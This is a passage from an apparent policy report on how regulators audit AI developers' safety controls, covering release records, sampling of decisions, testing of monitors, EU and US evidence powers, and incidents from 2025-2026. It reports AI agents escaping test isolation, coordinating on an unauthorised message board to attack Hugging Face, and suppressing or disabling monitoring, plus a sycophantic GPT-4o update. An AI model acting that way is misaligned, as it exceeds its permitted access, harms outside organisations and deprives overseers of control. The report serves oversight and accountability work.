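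Industry practice is the fairest standard in one respect, because a company can find out what its competitors do and copy it. A regulator can also prove industry practice with documents instead of choosing between rival experts. This may soon become easier, because companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

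But a whole industry can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable after barges sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court rejected the excuse that few other owners supplied them. AI developers' frameworks have a median score of 18%, so a developer could also meet the prevailing standard without having good controls.

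The argument for requiring the state of the art, meaning the best methods available, is that the possible harm is so large. Airlines learned from crashes, but an AI developer that helps to start an epidemic may not get a second chance. Leading developers also do much of the research on testing, so they can hardly claim not to know about it. The EU Code commits its signatories to a state-of-the-art framework. However, a method that appeared in a paper last month may not work, and some necessary methods do not exist yet, whereas the tug owners could have bought a radio. A fair version of this standard would require only methods that were available and reasonably well tested when the company made its decision.

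Using warnings from the company's own staff avoids much of this difficulty. If staff identified the danger before the release, the assessor doesn't need hindsight to see it, and the company can't complain that the regulator is imposing an outsider's opinion. But managers may respond by discouraging people from looking for problems or writing them down. Hindsight can also affect which documents the assessor chooses, because a large developer will have hundreds of memos about dangers that never materialised. The assessor should therefore ask how specific the warning was, how many others like it the company had received, and what it usually did about them.

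These standards work best in combination. Industry practice is a reasonable minimum for judging how much the company is to blame, but ignoring a specific warning or a cheap, proven control should count against the company even if its competitors were no better. English judges take a similar view when they sentence companies for safety offences. The state of the art is more useful for deciding what the company should do next, because it then has time to adopt better methods and is not being punished for having lacked them.

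Larch would do badly even under the more lenient standards. OpenAI's framework already gave its internal reviewers all the relevant materials, so Larch could have known that a summary was not enough. Larch's own reviewer had questioned the score of 18 in writing before the launch, and checking it would have meant opening one file.

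## Checking whether the controls worked in practice

A well-designed control doesn't work if staff skip it. In the first version of Larch, the company shipped one model without the independent reviewer's signature while she was ill. An assessor has to look at the company's other releases to find out whether this was a single lapse or a habit.

### Reconstructing the decisions

The assessor first needs a complete list of releases. Server logs are a better source for this than Larch's release papers, which may be missing for a model that bypassed the review. The logs record when customers or employees could first use each version of a model. Any version that appears in the logs but not in the papers needs an explanation.

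For each release, the assessor works out when the engineers finished the model, when the tests ended, who read the results, who approved the launch and when the model went live. The assessor then compares this history with the written procedure in force that day. For example, a signature dated the day after the launch means the model went out without approval.

Interviews can't replace the records, though they can help explain them. Under the American standard for auditing financial controls, auditors can't rely on staff's answers alone, and repeating the control counts as the strongest test. Someone who repeated Larch's review would open the raw results and find the swapped files.

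Four kinds of departure are worth counting:

| What to count | What a high number may mean | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, when an executive releases a model against the reviewer's advice | Managers treat the review as a formality | The executive had evidence that the reviewer lacked |
| Waivers, when someone gives permission to skip a step | Exceptions have become routine | Several urgent security fixes |
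| Late tests, which finish after the release decision | The launch date determines how much testing happens | Staff repeated an earlier test as an extra check |
| Unanswered alerts | Too few people read them | Staff had already dealt with the same problem |

These counts mean little without the total number of releases, since three waivers in four releases are much worse than three in 300. A count of zero can also be a sign of a problem. If a reviewer has never objected to any of 50 releases, the assessor should check whether she opens the files.

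The timing of alerts matters as much as their number. An investigator could use timestamps, for example, to check whether OpenAI met its 30-minute targets for raising and investigating alerts.

### Lapses and accepted practices

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used "normalisation of deviance" to describe how a group comes to accept departures from its own standards. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. Each of those flights had returned safely, so the engineers and their managers gradually accepted more damage as normal. On Vaughan's account, they mostly believed they were following the rules.

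Staff who have accepted a shortcut may honestly tell an investigator that they follow the procedure, so the investigator learns more from what they did after each departure from it. When someone at Larch forgets to get a signature, a colleague will probably notice and get it the next day. If going without a signature is normal, nobody reports it and new employees learn the habit from existing staff. Larch's launch schedule might not leave time for the reviewer to sign, which would suggest that managers expected to launch without her signature.

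The timing of missing signatures also helps explain them. A few scattered over several years look like lapses, but if they all come from the last week before a launch, the deadline is a more likely explanation than forgetfulness.

However, an accepted practice can be sensible even if it departs from the written procedure. For example, evaluators may use a harder test because the one in the procedure is too easy for current models. Larch should have updated the procedure, but a regulator that punished this as severely as a skipped test would encourage evaluators to keep running useless tests. The assessor should ask whether the substitute gave at least as much protection and whether anyone with authority approved it. If only one team had the habit and it did not last long, it may still be a team error rather than a company-wide failure.

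### What a sample can show

A large developer may make thousands of smaller decisions a year, such as minor updates and responses to alerts, and nobody can examine them all. Suppose an assessor picks 25 at random and finds that staff followed the procedure every time. If *p* is the true rate of deviations, the chance of 25 clean decisions is (1 − *p*)²⁵. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

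(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

The clean sample therefore still allows a true deviation rate of up to about 11%. A company that made 1,000 such decisions a year could break its own procedure more than 100 times and still have a reasonable chance of passing. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Decisions checked, with no deviations | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
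|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single deviation among the 25 would raise the limit from 11% to about 18%.

The calculation assumes that the assessor chose the decisions at random, so the company must not choose them. An assessor who suspects that staff cut corners before launches can examine those weeks separately, but should not use those results to estimate the rate for the whole year.

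Sampling works badly for major releases because there are so few of them. Suppose Larch makes eight a year and skips the independent review for two. An assessor who checks four at random will miss both about 21% of the time. The assessor can avoid this by checking all eight, which is more work but quite feasible.

Even a review of all eight releases can't show that the control is reliable. If all were clean, the control might still fail in up to 31% of similar future releases. The assessor can learn more by examining every test, sign-off and alert within each release, although errors in the same release may share a cause and so provide less evidence than unrelated errors would. This uncertainty matters less for punishing past conduct, because the authority mainly needs to know what the company did.

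### When AI systems run the controls

Some controls are AI systems, such as a model that grades test answers or one that monitors other models. Records may show that an automated grader ran before every release, but the company has to test separately whether the grader would have recognised a dangerous answer.

Human experts can check a grader by marking a set of answers themselves and comparing their marks with the grader's. Staff can check a monitor by planting known examples of forbidden behaviour among ordinary activity and counting how many it flags. The sampling arithmetic is the same, so a monitor that catches all 25 planted examples could still miss up to 11% of such behaviour. But planting examples often takes little work, and a company can lower that limit to 1% by planting 299 if the monitor catches them all. The limit applies only to behaviour like the planted examples, not to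 dangers nobody thought of.

The company should also count false alarms. A monitor that flags everything will catch every planted example, but the staff will soon stop reading its alerts.

Updating a grader or slightly changing its instructions can suddenly alter its results, so investigators need to know which version ran on each day and how well that version performed when tested. A grader built on the same model as the system it grades may also miss the same errors that system makes, so people should check a sample of the answers it passed as well as those it failed.

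AI systems have sometimes interfered with their monitoring, so an assessor should not treat a log without incidents as proof that none occurred. The European Commission convened its scientific panel of independent experts on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, and whether people can still monitor such models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right, a developer that reports few incidents may be failing to detect them.

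### How the European Commission gets evidence

According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents it keeps under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. That other information should include release records, waivers and alert logs. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a wrong or misleading answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send. Mondaq puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

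According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model, or have independent experts do so, when the company's answers are insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. Before asking for access, the AI Office may discuss internal testing and safeguards with the company.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators may get the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers that run it and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' work, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the company could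 see which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for.

When appointing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but it does not have to reject everyone who had one. An outright ban might exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

This access would let the Commission repeat a capability test that Larch had got wrong. It would not reveal who read the result or why an executive released the model, so the Commission would still depend on documents from the company. Articles 91 and 92 do not mention office searches or staff interviews. Mondaq explains that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including products a company builds on its own model. An inquiry into a chatbot might therefore allow interviews with employees that an inquiry into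 the underlying model would not, provided the questions concerned the chatbot.

The Commission can use its powers over models before it opens formal proceedings, and in urgent cases it can order interim measures. If it issues preliminary findings against a company, the company gets at least 21 days to reply in writing. The March 2026 draft had allowed only 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The 21-day minimum does not apply to requests for information, where the Commission sets a deadline for each request. The company can also see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out.

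### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them.) Some requests concerned copyright and training data, and others concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market.

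OpenAI and Anthropic had previously handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient. Virkkunen said in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* that all the companies had answered the August requests about safety. But on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, because it still lacked full information about the summer's incidents and had learned of some from the press.

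The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers should help show how often containment fails. As publicly described, however, the questions do not cover records of each release decision. The Commission would need those records to check whether a company followed its own procedure.

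The AI Office may struggle to examine such records even if it gets them. It had around 125 staff when The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* appeared, and Brando Benifei, one of the law's negotiators, called this far too few. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety. Getting access to a model can also be slow. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, although for part of that time it could not yet demand access.

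In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like evaluation results. To check release decisions, even a small team could start by choosing one recent launch per developer and asking for everything connected with it.

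### Subpoenas and whistleblowers

Virkkunen told ECO that several American states are also investigating. State attorneys general can generally issue subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents or give testimony, and California's can do so before filing a lawsuit. The FTC has a similar power. A company may ask a court to narrow an excessive demand, but must comply if it loses.

Testimony under oath would be especially useful in a case like Larch's. Investigators could question the evaluator, the reviewer and the head of the product division separately, then compare their accounts with the timestamps. In a written answer, the company may combine the three accounts into one that its lawyers have approved.

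Whistleblowers can tell an authority what to ask for. A demand for every document about a release might produce a million files, while an employee may know which meeting mattered and who objected. Under SB 53, large developers must give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report those risks internally. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler, and companies that build on another developer's model can complain to the Office. An informant may have seen only part of the process or may resent a former manager, so investigators should treat the informant's account as a lead to check against the records.

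### Outside reviews of compliance

An authority will have less to reconstruct if an outsider has already checked the company's releases. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues proposed that an independent party assess whether a developer is following its own framework. This differs from the outside testing of models under the EU Code. A tester might find Larch's model harmless even though the company had skipped half of its procedure, and would have no reason to mention the skipped steps.

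A reviewer who visits every six months has the large advantage of examining decisions while people still remember them and before anyone has a reason to defend them. After an incident, a regulator can also compare the company's conduct with the earlier reviews. If reviewers had reported the same late tests for two years, the company could hardly claim that it didn't expect the latest one.

Homewood and colleagues also discuss drawbacks, including the risks of leaking sensitive information and damaging the company's reputation. The risk to its reputation gives a company a reason to hire a lenient reviewer or limit what the reviewer sees. It would help if the reviewer chose which releases to examine and reported to the board, as internal auditors do. The AI Office has sought advice on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).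 That consultation concerned evaluations of models and their risks, but the same question arises for compliance reviewers, because the developer would usually pay them.

### Investigations led by lawyers

After a serious failure, companies often ask lawyers to investigate. Legal privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so an authority may be unable to see the best account of the failure. There is a good reason for this protection, because a company that had to hand over its lawyers' notes might decide not to investigate at all.

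In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. Larch could therefore use privilege to withhold its lawyer's notes of an interview with the evaluator, but not to withhold the results files or stop investigators from asking her what she did.

A company can't make an ordinary technical report privileged just by sending it through a lawyer. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. By that reasoning, an AI developer's routine study of a failed safety test should usually be available. A developer can better protect its legal advice by keeping it separate from the engineers' investigation of the cause.

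EU law is less settled, because the Implementing Regulation does not mention privilege. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has limited privilege to independent lawyers entitled to practise in Europe, and in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) it confirmed that advice from in-house lawyers is not covered. If the court took the same approach to the AI Act, the Commission might be able to demand an American developer's internal report even where an American prosecutor could not. The developer would probably resist, partly because people suing it in the United States might argue that it had given up its privilege by handing the report over.

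### Missing records

An authority normally has to prove a breach, and a missing record does not by itself show that staff skipped a control. But if every missing record counted in a developer's favour, a developer that kept no records would be the hardest to punish.

How much a missing record proves should depend on whether the company had to keep it. If Larch's framework requires a signed approval and none exists, Larch has broken that part of its procedure and should have to show by other means that the review took place. For example, the reviewer might have opened the raw results the evening before the release and sent the evaluation team a message approving them. The control then probably worked, and only the paperwork failed. If no rule required a record, its absence proves much less about that release, but it may still reveal a fault in the control's design, because nobody can check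 whether a control worked if it leaves no trace.

Assessors should count decisions with missing records separately instead of assuming they followed the procedure. If 20 of 25 sampled decisions followed the procedure and the records for the other five are missing, the deviation rate in the sample is between zero and 20%.

The reason records are missing matters too. American federal courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company if it failed to preserve them for a lawsuit and intended to deprive the other side of them, but not if it was merely careless. In the EU, failing to supply records can be a breach in its own right. Sorainen (2026) reports that in an inquiry under a different law, on foreign subsidies, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that the online retailer Temu had failed to comply with several requests for information and documents,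 including business records.

Storing every log that thousands of AI agents produce may be impractical, so a company can reasonably delete most of them on a fixed schedule. It has much less excuse for deleting the test results and approvals for a release. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, usually up to a maximum of ten years.

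## Recent failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Most of what outsiders know about the best-known failures of 2025 and 2026 comes from the companies. They usually make it fairly clear which control failed, but say much less about who knew of the weakness beforehand and why nobody fixed it. An authority would need to know both to judge how much the company was to blame.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained what had gone wrong.

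The update had done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. However, some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good test results, and later called this "the wrong call".

Staff seem to have followed the release procedure, so the fault was in its design. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the danger for some time. The company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but it had not yet made their work part of the release process.

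The A/B test was a poor substitute for the missing test. In training this version, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then measured whether users liked the result. A flattering model will tend to do well on both measures, so the A/B test was likely to share the reward's bias towards sycophancy.

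Only one release went wrong, but if OpenAI used the same process for ChatGPT's other updates, the cause was firm-wide. It is harder to say how much the company was to blame. No tester had named sycophancy as the problem, and a company that launches often will hear many vague complaints. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. An authority would want to know whether testers had been uneasy about any of those, and how OpenAI responded. If it had once held back an update because testers were uneasy, the April decision would look more like a misjudgement than part of a habit of ignoring them.

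The company limited the harm by withdrawing the update quickly. It also promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches even when A/B results are good. That policy would have given the testers' doubts more weight in April.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the standing instructions for Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review, in which colleagues check a change before it takes effect.

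This seems to be a company-wide failure rather than a team error, even though one person broke a sound rule, because xAI's systems presumably let employees skip review. Many software companies set up their systems so that a change can't go live until a second person has approved it. xAI promised new checks to ensure that employees couldn't change the instructions without review, which suggests that its systems hadn't enforced this before.

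There can be a good reason to let someone bypass review. If a chatbot starts giving dangerous answers at night, the engineer on duty may need to fix it at once. A sound design would alert a second person whenever anyone used this emergency access and require a review the next morning. xAI did not say in its statement whether the employee had such access, whether anyone got an alert, or whether somebody senior had asked for the change. A change requested by an executive would be a very different case from one made by a junior engineer acting alone.

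xAI had also had a warning. In February 2025 one of its co-founders blamed an employee for another change to Grok's instructions, made without anyone's approval, which told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. From then on the company knew that a single employee could alter what Grok told the public. It may have introduced or tightened its code review in response, which would count in its favour, but the May incident suggests that any new rule still relied on people's cooperation. On the public evidence the failure looks firm-wide, even if the employee acted alone.

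### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July 2026, apparently prompted by the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had accessed outside organisations' production systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The models should have been in isolated test environments. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left them connected to the internet.

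To judge the isolation, an authority needs the number of runs that were connected to the internet by mistake as well as the number of break-ins. Three incidents in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but that low rate doesn't establish that the control was reliable. Most of the runs may have had no internet connection, so they can't be used to judge what happens when isolation fails. If 300 runs had a connection by mistake, the control would have failed 300 times, and a model would have broken into somebody's systems in one in a hundred of those cases.

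It also needs to know how many separate mistakes there were. If one wrong setting caused all three incidents, they are evidence of one engineer's error that nobody caught. Three people each setting up an environment wrongly would make it much more likely that Anthropic had no routine check that its test environments were isolated. Such a check could be as simple as trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before starting the model, though it would not find every kind of gap.

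The late discovery is probably more serious than the wrong setting. If Anthropic learned of the incidents only by searching old records, its monitoring either raised no alarm at the time or raised one that nobody followed up. Teams usually share monitoring, so the late discovery is harder to treat as one team's failure.

Responsibility becomes less clear when an outside company builds or runs a test, because the developer and the contractor may each assume that the other has checked the isolation. Punto Informatico reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen has mentioned loss-of-control incidents at independent testing organisations as well as at developers. TSB's experience with its supplier suggests that the developer should check for itself, since a contractor's assurance may be little more than a statement of what it expects.

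Anthropic deserves some credit for searching its records, since a developer that never did so would have had no incidents to disclose and would have seemed safer. But we can't tell from the number of incidents whether this was a team error or a firm-wide failure. That depends on who configured the tests, who was supposed to check them, and what the monitoring recorded.

### The Hugging Face attack

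OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing the hacking abilities of several models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which makes sense in such a test because a model that refuses to hack reveals little about what it could do. But this left the isolated environment and the monitoring to provide nearly all the protection, and both failed.

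Working with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Activity on this scale should have been easier to notice than one agent's brief lapse.

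The weakness behind the Hugging Face incident was in the design of OpenAI's monitoring, and some employees knew about it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails the company already used on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

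OpenAI may have left those guardrails off because a monitor that looks for hacking will raise alarms constantly during a hacking test, and staff may stop reading them. OpenAI also reached its conclusion in a review after the attack, when its staff knew what to look for. An investigator could run the guardrails on ordinary cyber evaluations from the same month and count the false alarms. If there were few, it would be hard to explain why OpenAI had not used the guardrails.

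CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, dates the start of the agents' behaviour to May, more than two months before the attack. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If nobody saw an alert, the company may have had too few people or poor tools, but if somebody read it and let the tests continue, the case looks more like that of Exolum, a British fuel company that a judge found more culpable because it had failed to act on warnings.

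Accounts also differ on how OpenAI learned what its agents had done. California cites OpenAI's own claim that it only became aware of the loss of control when Hugging Face informed it, days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. In his account, OpenAI had already investigated internally and contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked, then learned that they had already been revoked and that its own agents were the attackers. This matters for judging OpenAI's detection, because in Willison's account the company had at least noticed that something was wrong inside its own network.

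The independent review can't settle much of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events happened that week, so it was a sensible place to start, and their 91-page analysis details how the agents collaborated. But whether this was a company-wide failure depends heavily on what staff saw and decided in May and June, and for that period outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own 37-page report.

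OpenAI's planned repairs give some idea of what it thought was wrong. They include network protections across all its research, regular automated security tests, more monitoring and a centralised process for responding to incidents. The centralised process suggests that warnings had previously gone to different people, none of whom saw the whole pattern. As with Boeing after its crashes, though, a company under this much pressure may change things that were working well enough.

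The failure looks firm-wide on the public record. It involved hundreds of agents and several models, the warning signs went back weeks, and OpenAI was using a monitor elsewhere in the company that might have caught the attack. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI attributes the breach to a systemic failure of alignment and security, but this is a paraphrase, so an authority should check OpenAI's exact wording before treating it as an admission. It remains unclear how much OpenAI was to blame, because the published accounts don't establish which managers knew about the gaps or why they accepted them.

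### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The lawsuit is the first by any state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Other states may follow, since Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states that is demanding information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

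The state alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested these models under strict control and constant oversight, which the state calls misleading. NPR reports a further allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

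The complaint brings two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, its for-profit company and up to 100 people or organisations that the state has not yet named. California wants civil penalties, any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order requiring the company to test its models safely.

SB 53 does not appear as a separate claim in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. California might still rely on a breach of it under the Unfair Competition Law, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes that claim as concerning misleading statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The older laws may fit better. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury,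 and nobody has reported any injuries from the attack on Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reports is more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. It is unclear what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, how many tests it ran, or how many of the cases came from the same environment. If all the cases came from one badly isolated environment, they would show a single long-lasting flaw, but if they came from environments run by different teams, it would be much harder to argue that OpenAI could reliably contain its agents anywhere.

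California blames OpenAI for the lack of detail. It alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing selected incidents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to produce more information.

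### What each side would have to prove

OpenAI has not yet set out a full defence, so its arguments in this table are possibilities.

| Claim | What California must show | What OpenAI could argue | Evidence likely to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements | Statements about testing were likely to deceive the public | The statements were accurate, too general to mislead anyone, or about released products only | Their exact wording and dates, compared with the monitoring in place at the time |
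| Unlawful or unfair practices | OpenAI broke another law, or the court considers its conduct unfair | Nobody at the company knew of or intended the intrusions, and the tests served a legitimate purpose | Which warnings reached which managers |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares | The attack affected particular organisations, not the public, and new safeguards have reduced the risk | The other incidents, especially any since the company's repairs |

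California doesn't have to prove a firm-wide failure to win any of these claims. One misleading statement could be enough for the first, and the state would not need to show that OpenAI meant to deceive. The allegation about culture would matter more when the court decides how severely to punish the company and what changes to order.

Proving that allegation would require evidence of specific decisions. For example, an email in which a manager refused better monitoring because it would slow down training would be much stronger evidence than general remarks about moving fast. OpenAI could point to decisions that delayed its work, such as pausing a major training run over cyber risks. But it made that decision after the attack, so the pause is weak evidence of what the culture was like before.

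The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and that its test environment was flawed from the start, which don't fit together perfectly. Breaking the policies would be a failure of operation, and the policies themselves may have been good. But if the test environment was badly designed, following them might not have helped. Both allegations could be true of different controls. OpenAI has the reverse problem, because the more convincingly it shows that staff followed the rules, the more it invites the question of why the rules let this happen.

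The two sides will probably also argue about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. California calls it "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI and Hugging Face's chief executive both called it unprecedented. Both descriptions may be right. Few people would have predicted that 700 agents would work together, but the controls only had to stop agents from leaving the test environment, and OpenAI had signs weeks earlier that agents were doing so.

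OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" that showed what highly capable agents can do "without proper safeguards", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The company presumably meant to warn the world, but California could present the comment as an admission about OpenAI's own safeguards.

California will also want to show that the danger continues. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's early October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Better monitoring is a large part of OpenAI's repair plan, but it will achieve little if the agents can switch it off. But OpenAI found and reported this problem itself, which could equally suggest that it is now looking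 harder for such problems.

### Does it matter that every laboratory has the problem?

Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. There is some truth in this, since Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, and Virkkunen has also mentioned Google DeepMind.

How much this excuses OpenAI depends on what the shared problem is. Pusateri described it as misalignment, meaning that models act against their developer's instructions or goals. No developer knows how to prevent this reliably, so it would be unfair to punish one company for failing to. But California's case is mostly about isolation and monitoring, which are meant to limit the damage when a model misbehaves, and a company that knows it can't fully control its models has more reason to do both well.

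Poor containment across the industry would show that the industry's standard is low, but a company that meets a low standard can still be liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, the tugboat owners were liable for not supplying radios, even though few of their competitors supplied them. OpenAI's position may be weaker than theirs, because its products already had guardrails that, by its own account, would have detected the attack. It can't blame industry practice for its own failure to use a control it had built. It would do better to argue that those guardrails were impractical during hacking tests, and a court could examine the evidence for that.

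Competition may also explain why several laboratories failed in similar ways. If each tested quickly because the others did, no single company could have slowed down without falling behind. A court might therefore blame OpenAI somewhat less than if it had been the only careless developer. But the pressure would still have affected the whole company, so the failure would still be company-wide.

The laboratories are not necessarily equally at fault. California's figure for OpenAI is more than 80, and Anthropic's review found three, but the two companies may have counted different things and searched with different care. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. A low count could therefore mean good containment or poor detection. To compare the companies fairly, a regulator would have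 to give them all the same definition and ask each how many tests it ran.

NPR reports that California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, which makes the complaint about being singled out a more practical concern. If the company that publishes a detailed report is also the first to face a lawsuit, others may publish less. In September OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it was unsure of their significance, and the state should want other developers to copy it. But if the state ignored everything a company disclosed, the company could escape punishment by confessing. California also alleges that OpenAI withheld the most important details. If the state proves this, OpenAI will have a weak claim to leniency for openness.

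### The European inquiries

The European Commission has made less progress than California. Virkkunen described its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic to ECO as a series of requests for information, which are always the first step, though some news reports call it an investigation. She said that opening investigations was also possible. When Hardwareluxx reported on the inquiry, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. On 24 November, Uuk described the Commission as still gathering information.

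Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but the Commission still lacked complete information. The companies may have left things out, they may not have known about every incident themselves, or the law may not have required a report in each case. Only the first would suggest concealment. The companies' answers to the Commission's November questions may at least show which controls they now consider inadequate.

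The Commission may face a legal fight before it can judge those controls, because it is still disputed whether the AI Act covers models in testing. The companies' signatures on the voluntary Code of Practice would not settle that question.

It is also unclear how much pressure the companies are under to answer fully. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission can either request information or require it by formal decision, and nobody had disclosed which it had done with OpenAI and Anthropic. Several civil society groups want the Commission to be ready to evaluate the models itself, impose fines and even remove models from the European market. The Commission would still need OpenAI's internal records from May and June to learn who at the company saw the warnings and why the tests continued.

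## Making the failure the company's own fault

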